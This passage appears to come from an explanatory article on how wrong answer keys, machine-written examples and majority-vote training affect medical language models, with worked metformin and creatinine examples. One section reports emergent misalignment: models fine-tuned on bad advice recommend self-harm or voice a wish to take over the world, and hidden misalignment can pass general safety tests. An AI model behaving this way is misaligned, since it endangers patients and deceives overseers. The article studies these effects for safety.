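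Repetition probably explains much of this. Nearly a third of Aloe's medical examples, about 506,000, are machine-written explanations of multiple-choice questions. For most of the exam questions, Llama was told to summarise the case, discuss each option and then choose one. Every such example teaches the model to reason aloud like a careful clinician, but only a few can cover metformin and kidney function.

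Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, the parts that control which earlier words influence the next one. The model learned to answer in the right format and kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. A developer who wants to improve a model's bedside manner without teaching it new medical content could do this deliberately. With ordinary fine-tuning, a developer who stops early may get much the same result by accident and believe the model has learned medicine.

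A model's style can even improve while its knowledge gets worse. In a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 general instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. An AI judge preferred the original model's replies to reference answers 38.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's replies 50.5% of the time. Over the full training run, accuracy on a separate set of facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The drop is small, but anyone judging the model only by how its answers read would have missed it.

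None of these experiments used medical answers, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown. But a model that has learned the style first can endanger a patient by explaining in fluent clinical language how the kidneys clear metformin and then recommending the wrong dose.

### Wrong medical advice can change behaviour outside medicine

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models on insecure computer code. Turner and colleagues then produced it with three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on these datasets can recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world when asked unrelated questions.

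OpenAI's researchers tested the effect more widely in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields and, separately, on correct advice in the same fields. Only the incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, so the cause was the wrong content rather than the extra training. Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment when the grader rewarded bad advice. On average, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for developers who rely on non-medical reviewers, who are most likely to miss subtle errors.

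It is not clear why a model generalises in this way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests that the model may be adopting an "evil" persona. On this view, training makes the model imitate a character who would give such advice and who also behaves badly on other subjects. The type of bad example also seems to matter. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. In a medical assistant, harmful recommendations are the more immediate danger.

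All the advice in Turner and colleagues' medical dataset was bad, whereas most answers in an ordinary medical dataset like Aloe's are probably right. The OpenAI team found that broad misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect data. Human-written data caused it only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Activation Oracles* trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each of the three bad-advice datasets mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Bad medical advice caused negligible misalignment in both models. The only clear effect came from financial advice in one model, which gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, plus or minus 8 points.

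In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also seemed to reverse the damage, fully suppressing the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which diluting the bad data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests. The misalignment still appeared when prompts resembled the original training data. A medical model with this problem could pass a general safety test and still give harmful answers to patients.

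Medical exams may not reveal the problem either. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to recommend dangerous drug combinations. The model still scored 80.2% on MedQA, compared with 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers, though it lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its main models, including one specially pretrained to improve its behaviour, became misaligned after training on each of the three bad-advice datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in very large ones. Part of the gap may come from differences in how each team trained its models and what it counted as consistent.

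*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models mastered their training task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Gekhman and colleagues found that early stopping also limits the damage from training on new facts. Early stopping is an easy precaution for a developer whose examples no doctor has read, but it does not help with wrong answers that a model learns quickly.

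### Do medical models do worse than general ones?

If unreviewed example answers did serious damage, medical models might score below general models of the same size. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of small models for comparison with their own training method. They used four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and averaged each model's accuracy over sixteen attempts per question.

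| Model | Type | Average of four tests | MedQA, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Medical | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Medical | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| m1 7B | Medical | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| Meerkat 8B | Medical | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Meditron3 8B | Medical | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Med42 8B | Medical | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 57.5% | 53.2% |
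| Ministral 8B | General | 52.0% | 47.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical | 40.8% | 36.3% |

The gap between OpenBioLLM's 40.8% and Llama's 63.5% does not show that bad data was to blame. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that OpenBioLLM's training data is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it a doctor checked. Its developers also started from an older base model, because OpenBioLLM came out in April 2024, before Llama 3.1. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe Meta's own fine-tuning of the general Llama as particularly thorough and suspect that it included healthcare data too.

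How testers prompt models and read their answers can also change the ranking. On the same five-option version of MedQA, Ren and colleagues measured 51.8% for Llama 3.1, about 12 points lower than Fan and colleagues did. Med42 scored about the same in both studies, with 56.2% in Ren's and 57.5% in Fan's. Llama therefore beats Med42 by six points in Fan's study but loses by four in Ren's. A model can lose marks on questions it got right if the scoring software doesn't recognize how its answers are worded, and this may have happened to OpenBioLLM.

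A fairer test compares each medical model with the general model it was built from. Ren and colleagues did this for 13 medical models on eight benchmarks. Twelve of the models scored higher than their general models, by 4% to 19% in relative terms. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, scored 20% lower, apparently because of irregularities in its weights. Much of the training data for such models is machine-written, so this is good evidence that unreviewed answers can raise test scores. The gains may not carry over to patient care, because many of the benchmarks are exams, as is much of the training material.

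Ren and colleagues therefore built a second test from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. The models had to choose a missing medication or the right procedures from eight options. Google's MedGemma 4B scored 27% below its base model on this test, after scoring 17% above it on the first set of benchmarks. All nine medical models built on Llama improved, by between 23% and 52%, but their base models had scored very low. The same HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe produced a 31% gain on Llama but only 1.5% on Qwen 2.5, which had started with a much higher score. Among the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, a general model with no added medical fine-tuning, had the best average on both tests.

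## Wrong answer keys and what training on them does

Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that matches the key, even when the key is wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated how many keys in a popular medical dataset were wrong, then trained a model on them to see how much harm they did.

### How GPT-4 helped write the keys for MedCalc-Bench

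The task in the dataset, MedCalc-Bench, is to work out medical scores from a patient's notes. Doctors use such scores to help decide which patients to admit and how to treat them. The LACE score, for instance, estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after going home. A patient who is admitted as an emergency and stays four days gets 4 points for the length of stay and 3 for the emergency. Other illnesses add 2 points and two recent emergency visits add 2 more, for a total of 11.

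MedCalc-Bench has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions of this kind, covering 55 calculators. The notes describe real patients from published medical papers. The developers, at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools, automated most of the work on the answer keys. GPT-3.5 matched each note to a calculator, GPT-4 picked out the values it needed, and a Python script used those values to compute a score. The developers then reviewed the test questions by hand. Other teams have since trained models on the dataset, and Anthropic used it as one of two medical benchmarks when it launched Claude for Healthcare.

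To check the keys, Ye and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers to every test question and about half of the training questions. The team gave Gemini the note and the question but not the existing key. Gemini could search the web, run code, or reply that the note did not support an answer. Five copies worked on each question, and the team generally accepted an answer only if at least four copies gave it.

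That produced 887 accepted answers for the test set. Of these, 220 differed from the original key by more than 5%, and Gemini marked the score as impossible to compute from the notes in another 66 cases. Together, these cases make up 27.3% of the 1,047 test questions. In a separate check of the original keys and their workings, Gemini flagged 26.6% of the keys as likely errors, spread over 40 of the 55 calculators.

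The team describes 27% as a minimum because it counts the answer keys as correct for the 160 questions on which the copies could not agree. Excluding those questions raises the share to 32%. Both figures depend on Gemini, which also makes mistakes. Another team reviewed the same test set at about the same time with a clinician's help and recommended removing only 10.3% of the questions.

### What was wrong with the keys

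Some errors began with a misread value. One question asked for the albumin-corrected anion gap of a 58-year-old man with diabetes who had arrived at hospital with dangerously acidic blood. The anion gap helps doctors find the cause of the acidity, and the correction accounts for the level of albumin, a protein in the blood. The basic gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, which for him was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, far above normal. The correction adds 2.5 for each gram per decilitre of albumin below 4 and subtracts 2.5 for each gram above. His notes gave no albumin level, so GPT-4 used his haemoglobin, 17.1, which would be an impossible level of albumin. The script subtracted 32.75 and stored −2.75 as the answer key. A model trained on keys like this would be rewarded for reporting a negative gap when a man in intensive care had a basic gap of 30.

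In other cases, GPT-4 read the notes correctly but the script miscalculated the score. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how conscious a patient is by adding points for eye movement, speech and limb movement. The MedCalc-Bench script counted one of these values twice, which made the patient look more alert than they were.

Other questions had no correct value to use as the key. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, so doctors use a formula to correct the sodium reading. One question applied this formula to a woman whose blood sugar was a dangerously low 33 mg/dL. A careful doctor would say that the formula does not apply, but every original key was a number or a date. Training on such questions teaches a model to calculate an answer when it should decline. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping these questions in the dataset and changing their keys to "not computable",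 so that a model can be rewarded for declining.

Researchers call errors in answer keys label noise. The noise is random if the errors are scattered and systematic if the same error keeps recurring. A language model's misreadings are probably a mixture of both, since it may confuse haemoglobin with albumin once or habitually. Errors from a faulty script are always systematic, because the script repeats its mistake for every patient whose values trigger it.

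The error rate in MedCalc-Bench does not apply to MedQA, whose answers come from board exams rather than from GPT-4 reading a patient's notes and a script adding up points. Errors in MedQA are more likely to come from outdated guidance.

### Doctors' answers to 50 disputed questions

Three physicians on the team then answered 50 test questions, chosen from those where the original and recomputed keys disagreed most. Each question went to one physician, who usually answered it without seeing either key. Their answers matched the recomputed keys on 37 questions (74%) and the original keys on 10 (20%).

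Because the team picked the most disputed cases, these percentages do not describe the whole dataset. They are good evidence that the recomputed keys are better where the two sets differ, but the recomputed keys still did not match the doctor's answers in about a quarter of the cases. The comparison was also lenient for most whole-number scores, because it accepted any answer within one point of the doctor's.

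The doctors' comments explain part of the remaining disagreement. Many notes follow a patient for weeks, and the question does not specify which day's values to use. Scoring rules also change. For example, doctors judge the risk of overdose by converting a patient's opioid dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 80 mg of methadone a day is multiplied by 12, giving 960 mg, while the current guidance uses 4.7, giving 376 mg. Some US states still publish the older figures. A doctor could defend either answer, but a single key will mark one of them wrong. Because the study had only one doctor per question, it cannot show how often a second doctor would have disagreed.

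Wrong keys also distort test scores. In February 2026 Ye and colleagues ran four leading models on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original keys, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected keys. When the team tried to reproduce Anthropic's published results for Claude, the original keys gave the closest match, so the published results probably understate what Claude could do. MedCalc-Bench's developers have released several revised versions since November 2025, one of which appears to replace about 70% of the test questions and answers.

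### Two copies of one model, trained on different keys

Ye and colleagues tested how the errors affect training by training two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B, one on the original keys and the other on Gemini's. They used GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question. Both copies were given the same 4,593 training questions in the same order and generated eight answers to each. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on coming within 5% of the key, and the other tenth on presenting the answer in the right format.

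| Test | Original keys | Recomputed keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by doctors | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test questions, graded against Gemini's keys | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedQA, first sampling setting | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| MedQA, second sampling setting | 78.2% | 78.4% |

Both copies started at 28% on the doctors' questions. The copy trained on the original keys still gained about ten points, although most of the original keys for those questions were wrong. It probably learned to read notes and calculate from training questions with correct keys, and some of that skill carried over. Part of the gain may also come from learning to present answers properly.

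The doctors' questions give the most trustworthy comparison, but there are only 50 of them. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the gap of 13.5 points amounts to about seven questions. The team reports a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points. That interval looks too narrow to account for the choice of patients, and probably reflects how much the scores varied between saved versions of the models late in training.

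The 887-question test is much larger, and the gap there was 8.7 points before rounding. But its grading keys came from the same process as the keys that one copy of the model had trained on. If all five copies of Gemini misunderstood a scoring rule in the same way, the model trained on their answers would learn the mistake and get credit for it, so the true gap could be smaller. Training on the recomputed keys gave higher scores in all nine combinations of training settings that the team tried, but the team used only one small model.

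On MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the copy trained on better keys scored about 1 point higher on average. Training on wrong keys for medical scores therefore did little damage to the model's wider medical knowledge. As with the planted misinformation described earlier, a MedQA score would hardly reveal the damage from the wrong keys.

No doctor had checked the training keys for either copy. The better copy learned from keys written by Gemini, and the worse one from keys that GPT-4 had helped to write. The doctors answered only test questions, which provided independent evidence about which set of keys to trust. The experiment is good evidence that correct keys matter, but it does not show that a doctor has to write each one.

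### When wrong keys slow learning and when they reverse it

A model can learn from a grader that makes mistakes, provided the grader favours right answers overall. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the condition for GRPO. They used a quantity called Youden's index:

*J* = (share of right answers that earn a reward) − (share of wrong answers that earn a reward)

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. One that rewards 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7. One that rewards right and wrong answers equally often has a *J* of 0, whatever the rate.

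*J* matters because of how GRPO calculates an answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 1 or 0, the average reward of right answers is the share of them that earn a 1, and the same goes for wrong answers. The average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong answers is therefore *J*/σ. The update makes right answers more probable if *J* is positive and wrong answers more probable if it is negative.

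Rad and colleagues then followed a single question through training. In the simplest case, with *p* as the probability that the model answers wrongly and η as the learning rate, they found

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines whether training raises or lowers accuracy. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear and accuracy climbs towards 100%. If *J* is zero, training has no systematic effect. If *J* is negative, wrong answers become more common until the model no longer gives the correct one.

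As long as *J* stays above zero, noise affects how fast the model learns but not its final performance. The team estimates that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code using rewards with artificial errors. As the theory predicts, its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

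In practice, developers stop training long before accuracy reaches its limit, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. The equation also shows that learning is slow when the model is nearly always wrong. With a perfect grader, accuracy improves about twelve times as fast on a question the model gets wrong half the time as on one it gets wrong 95% of the time. If the model never produces the right answer, there is nothing to reward and it does not improve.

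The condition applies to each question separately. If the answer key for a question is right, *J* for that question is 1. If the key is wrong, right answers never earn a reward, so *J* is negative if the model ever gives the wrong answer in the key and zero if it never does.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces that answer and inactive if it does not. The albumin key of −2.75 is probably inactive for most models. None of the model's eight answers would match it, so all would earn the same reward and the question would be wasted but harmless. A key that matches a mistake the model already makes is active, and training on it reinforces the mistake.

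To compare the two kinds of noise, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 maths problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct keys with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers the model had just given. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests. The trained versions scored as follows.

| Share of keys that were wrong | Inactive noise | Active noise |
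|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 of the 800 problems had a correct key, but the model gained more than 11 points. With 90% active noise, it scored lower than before training. The gap between scores with the two kinds of noise was wider on three tests outside maths. When half the keys were wrong, the model scored 57.2% on those tests with inactive noise and 49.1% with active noise.

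The active-noise scores are surprisingly good up to 70%, given that *J* is negative for every question with an active wrong key. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the model improved on wrongly keyed questions about as fast as on the others. They attribute this to carry-over, in which practice on one problem improves the model's reasoning on the next. Later in training, results on the two groups of questions diverged as the wrong keys took effect.

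Their theory gives a threshold for this early phase. On average, the right answers to wrongly keyed questions keep gaining ground if the share of wrong keys is below

γ*G*c / (γ*G*c + *G*n)

where γ measures the carry-over, and *G*c and *G*n are the strength of the push from correct and wrong keys. If the two pushes are equally strong, this simplifies to γ/(1 + γ). The model could then tolerate up to 50% wrong keys with a γ of 1, but only about 9% with a γ of 0.1. The result assumes that the model starts out preferring the right answer to the wrong one in the key. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do, because a lot depends on whether the correctly keyed questions teach what the wrongly keyed ones get wrong.

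### A faulty script in a mostly correct dataset

The following example uses made-up numbers to show how a model's average score can rise while it learns to get one calculation wrong.

Creatinine clearance is an older estimate of kidney function. One standard formula multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by their weight in kilograms, divides by 72 times their creatinine, and, for women, multiplies the result by 0.85. If the 70-year-old woman on metformin weighs 65 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4, her clearance is about 38. A script that left out the 0.85 would give 45. A doctor who applied the metformin thresholds to these numbers would halve her maximum dose at 38 but not at 45.

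Now suppose a training set has 1,000 questions and 270 wrong keys, close to the rate that Ye and colleagues estimated for MedCalc-Bench. The faulty script produced 100 of the wrong keys, all for women's creatinine clearance. The other 170 are scattered among the remaining questions, and the model never produces the wrong answers in those keys. At the start of training, the model gets every kind of question right half the time. On the clearance questions, half of its wrong answers come from omitting the 0.85 factor, an easy mistake to make.

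Across the whole dataset, 73% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers earn a reward. The 5% arises because half the wrong answers to a tenth of the questions match the faulty script. *J* is 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68, which looks good. But for women's creatinine clearance alone, *J* is −0.5, because no right answers earn a reward and half of the wrong ones do.

If training brings the model to 90% on the other 900 questions and to zero on these 100, its overall accuracy rises from 50% to 81%. A developer watching the average would think the training had succeeded. If the same script also generated the test keys, the test would mark 45 as correct and the model would appear to have mastered the calculation.

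Training on the other questions is unlikely to help here. The model can learn from them to read notes carefully and do arithmetic, but they contain nothing about the 0.85 factor. Questions about men's creatinine clearance might even make things worse, because the formula for men does not have that factor. If the same number of errors were scattered across all the calculators, the model would still have plenty of correct keys to learn from for each one.

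### Why studies of noise tolerance disagree

Published experiments seem to contradict each other about how many wrong answer keys a model can tolerate. Most of them use maths or computer code, where researchers can easily check answers and add errors on purpose.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier claims that wrong keys hardly matter. One team had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong keys by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the software had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, they removed 16.4% of the data.

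They then trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. Depending on the test, it scored 8.5% to 10% lower than the same model trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

This is strong evidence against the claim that keys can be entirely wrong without much harm. But real datasets are rarely that bad, and the loss was much smaller at lower noise levels. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 1.5% with 10% wrong keys, and they found no noise level at which the loss disappeared.

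*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. The study tested seven combinations of model and subject, using each model's most frequent wrong answer as the incorrect key. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most combinations performed about as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models got worse in the same subjects once half the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

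Some of the disagreement comes from the teams' different baselines. A model "keeps its gains" if it is better than it was before training, while Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of one trained on clean data. Both can be true of the same model. With 50% active noise, Yang and colleagues' model scored 35.5%, well above its starting point of 24.8% but below the 38.2% it reached with 10% noise.

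How well a model tolerates wrong keys also depends heavily on what it already knows. Rahman and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance to the large amount of maths in its pretraining. In maths, Llama earned almost the same training reward however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. After the team gave a small Llama model extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of maths text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions, it could learn even with 70% of the keys wrong.

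If the same holds in medicine, wrong keys should do less harm on questions about common conditions than on questions about rare ones, which models have learned less about. Rahman and colleagues also removed every problem that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts, so the model had some chance of being rewarded for the right answer on every remaining problem with a correct key. Wrong keys might do more harm in a medical dataset that hasn't been filtered this way.

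The most reassuring study used a much milder kind of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and graded them with automatic tests. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of answers with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the model trained on a problem. If that probability is 20% and the model trains on a problem ten times, its grades will be reversed about twice, whereas a wrong key in a file would be wrong all ten times.

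Reversing the grades with probability *q* gives every problem a *J* of 1 − 2*q*, which is negative only when *q* is above 50%. The results fit what Rad and colleagues would predict. Scores stayed within 1 point of those from clean training up to 20% noise and fell by 2 points at 30%. At 40%, where *J* is only 0.2, the best scores were about 8 points lower, probably because the model needed far more training than it got. At 50%, they were 30 points lower.

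The estimates of these small losses are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold, and they note that their experiments do not cover a grader that keeps making the same mistake.

Another experiment used 250 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, which are closer to a medical exam. The model scored 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% noise, with only one run of each. This is encouraging for datasets whose errors are random and change from one encounter to the next, but we can learn little from it about errors caused by a faulty script or an outdated guideline.

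Even keys chosen at random can do serious damage if they stay the same throughout training. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number, their model scored 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training. A random number will occasionally match one of the model's answers. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is about +3.9, so training strongly reinforces that wrong answer. There were also no correct keys to counteract this effect, whereas Yang and colleagues always left at least 10% of the keys correct.

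Errors that people make in practice seem to be more harmful than redrawn noise. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that teaches models to turn questions into database queries, and found that 372 of the human-written answers (62%) were wrong. All five models they tried, from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original answers than when trained on corrected versions. In MedCalc-Bench, about 27% wrong keys came with a loss of 8.7 points, compared with 2 points for 30% redrawn noise in the programming experiment. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the theory also predicts more harm from errors that persist and follow a pattern.

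Better training algorithms have not solved the problem so far. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the keys wrong, and all remained at least 3.1% below clean training. One was designed for noisy rewards, and the researchers even gave it the true error rates. But it assumes that errors occur at random, regardless of the question, so it cannot detect that one calculator is always wrong. Yang and colleagues had more success by replacing suspect keys with the model's own most common answer, but that helps only when that answer is right.

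## Models that label their own training questions

One way to fix wrong answer keys is to replace each suspect key with the answer the model gives most often. Test-time reinforcement learning does this for every question, so it needs no answer keys. It is called "test-time" because the model usually trains on the same questions it is about to be tested on, without seeing their answers.

### How a model votes on its own answers

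Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method. For each question, their procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Software extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, meaning an answer from a model that training then treats as the key.
4. Every answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
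5. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the 64 answers, and the cycle starts again with the updated model.

This works well in maths. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult US competition, after training without the correct answers. It also ended up more accurate than its original majority votes, because its votes improved as it trained.

The same paper's results on science questions are an early warning for medicine. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, that Qwen model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Five other models gained 1.2 to 4.9 points, much less than most of them gained in maths.

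### Why the method appeals in medicine

Fan and colleagues want to train medical models without expert labels partly because of the cost, but also because patients differ between hospitals and specialties, and privacy rules often stop a hospital from sending its data to outside labellers. With majority voting, a hospital could in principle adapt a model to its own clinicians' questions without sending its data elsewhere.

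Medicine also lacks the automatic checks available in maths and programming. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) states that "no executable check decides clinical correctness".

No public evidence shows which medical products, if any, use majority-vote training. The experiments described here all ran on research benchmarks, and the companies' training disclosures are too general to show whether their products use this method.

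Early medical results are mixed. In *Med-Evo*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried plain majority voting on questions about medical images. On closed questions (such as yes-or-no questions) in SLAKE, one of their three datasets, a general Qwen model rose from 68.7% to 72.7% and MedVLM-R1, a medical model, rose from 61.4% to 71.3%. But MedVLM-R1 fell from 44.0% to 38.5% on another dataset, VQA-Med. The VQA-Med scores are consistent with a test of 109 questions, which would make the fall about six questions, so it could partly be chance.

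### Training strengthens the answer the model already favours

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) explains why results vary so much. It shows that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its own answers, all have the same basic effect, which the paper calls sharpening. They make whichever answer the model favours at the start more and more probable.

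For majority voting, suppose the winning answer has probability *p*. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is a number greater than 1 that depends on how strongly the training penalises drift from the earlier model. Each such round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by *k*, and nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is right.

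Suppose, with made-up starting probabilities, that the model gives the right answer to the metformin question, "halve the maximum dose", 30% of the time. It chooses "stop metformin" 45% of the time because it has read so many pages with the old creatinine rule. It chooses "stay on 2,000 mg" 15% of the time and "reduce to 1,500 mg" 10% of the time. If each round doubles the odds of the winning answer, "stop metformin" rises from 45% to 62%, 77%, 87%, 93% and then 96% over five rounds, while the right answer falls from 30% to 2%. Real updates move only part of the way each round, and the proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning, but the probabilities move in the same direction.

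Sharpening therefore helps on questions where the model's preferred answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, the model's answer changed between right and wrong.

When trained on about 17,000 maths problems, the same model first improved and then got worse. Early on, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers on three maths tests. Later, the model's answers kept agreeing more with each other while their accuracy fell. The team tuned the settings of five such methods, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The choice of starting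 model mattered more than the settings. A base Llama model collapsed within 40 steps, whereas more than 80% of a fine-tuned Qwen model's rewards were still correct at the end of the run.

Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on other maths tests. They think that so few problems change the model only locally. However, the model still learned the wrong answers to those 32 problems, which would matter most to a hospital that trained a model on its own questions.

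### The same questions with four options

Fan and colleagues tested majority-vote training on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 67.1%, with the biggest gain on DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases. Its answers to the same question became much less varied, but its majority answer over 16 attempts did not become more accurate.

Medical questions might simply be harder than maths problems, so the team trained the same model on problems from the AMC, another US maths competition, in two formats. In one, the model wrote its own answer, and in the other it chose from four options. The questions and training procedure were otherwise the same. Accuracy climbed steadily in the free-form version, but in the multiple-choice version it rose at first and then collapsed.

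Wrong answers coincide more often when a question has fewer possible answers. A model can make dozens of different mistakes on a maths problem and usually reach a different number each time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, every mistake leads to one of three wrong choices, so one of them can easily win the vote.

Researchers measure this with reward accuracy, the share of sampled answers that receive the same reward a correct answer key would give them. Here is the calculation for the metformin question.

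| Answer | Share of samples | Reward it deserves | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the maximum dose (right) | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Stop metformin | 45% | 0 | 1 |
| Stay on 2,000 mg | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce to 1,500 mg | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two rows get what they deserve, so reward accuracy is 25%.

Now suppose the question asks for a patient's creatinine clearance and the model has to write a number. It gives the right number 8% of the time and the most common wrong one 10% of the time. The other 82% of its answers are spread over many other wrong numbers. The majority vote is wrong again, but that 82% correctly gets no reward, so reward accuracy is 82%.

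Label accuracy is the share of questions on which the majority answer is right. Fan and colleagues subtract it from reward accuracy to get the protection gap. When the majority answer is right, all the rewards are right too, so the gap is the share of all rewards that are right even though the majority answer is wrong. On the AMC problems, the gap was 0.246 (about a quarter of all rewards) in free form and 0.001 (about one in a thousand) with four options.

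Training itself can shrink the gap. In the metformin example, after five rounds of doubling, the two harmless wrong options together make up less than 2% of the samples, so almost every reward on that question is wrong.

A reward accuracy of 82% makes training less harmful but does not teach the model the right answer. The 8% of answers that are correct still get no reward, and the most common wrong answer still gets one. The index *J*, which is negative when training favours wrong answers, is about −0.11 for the free-form question, compared with −0.64 for the multiple-choice one. The model can improve on the free-form question only through what it learns from other questions.

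Free-form medical answers are also hard to tally. "Halve the metformin" and "reduce to 500 mg twice daily" are the same advice for this patient, but simple software counts them as different answers. Xu and colleagues instead converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used the answer closest to the average as the pseudo-label. They also gave partial credit for similar answers. MedVLM-R1 then reached 48.6% on the closed VQA-Med questions, where plain voting had lowered its score, although closed questions still earned only full credit or none. Similar wording is a risky guide to dosage, however, because "1,000 mg" and "2,000 mg" differ by a single character.

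### Asking again no longer exposes the error

People often check an uncertain answer by asking a second time. Before training, the model in the metformin example would give two different answers about 68% of the time, so a careful user would notice a problem. After five rounds of doubling, the answers would differ only about 7% of the time, and the user would nearly always get "stop metformin" twice. Software that treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign of confidence would have the same problem.

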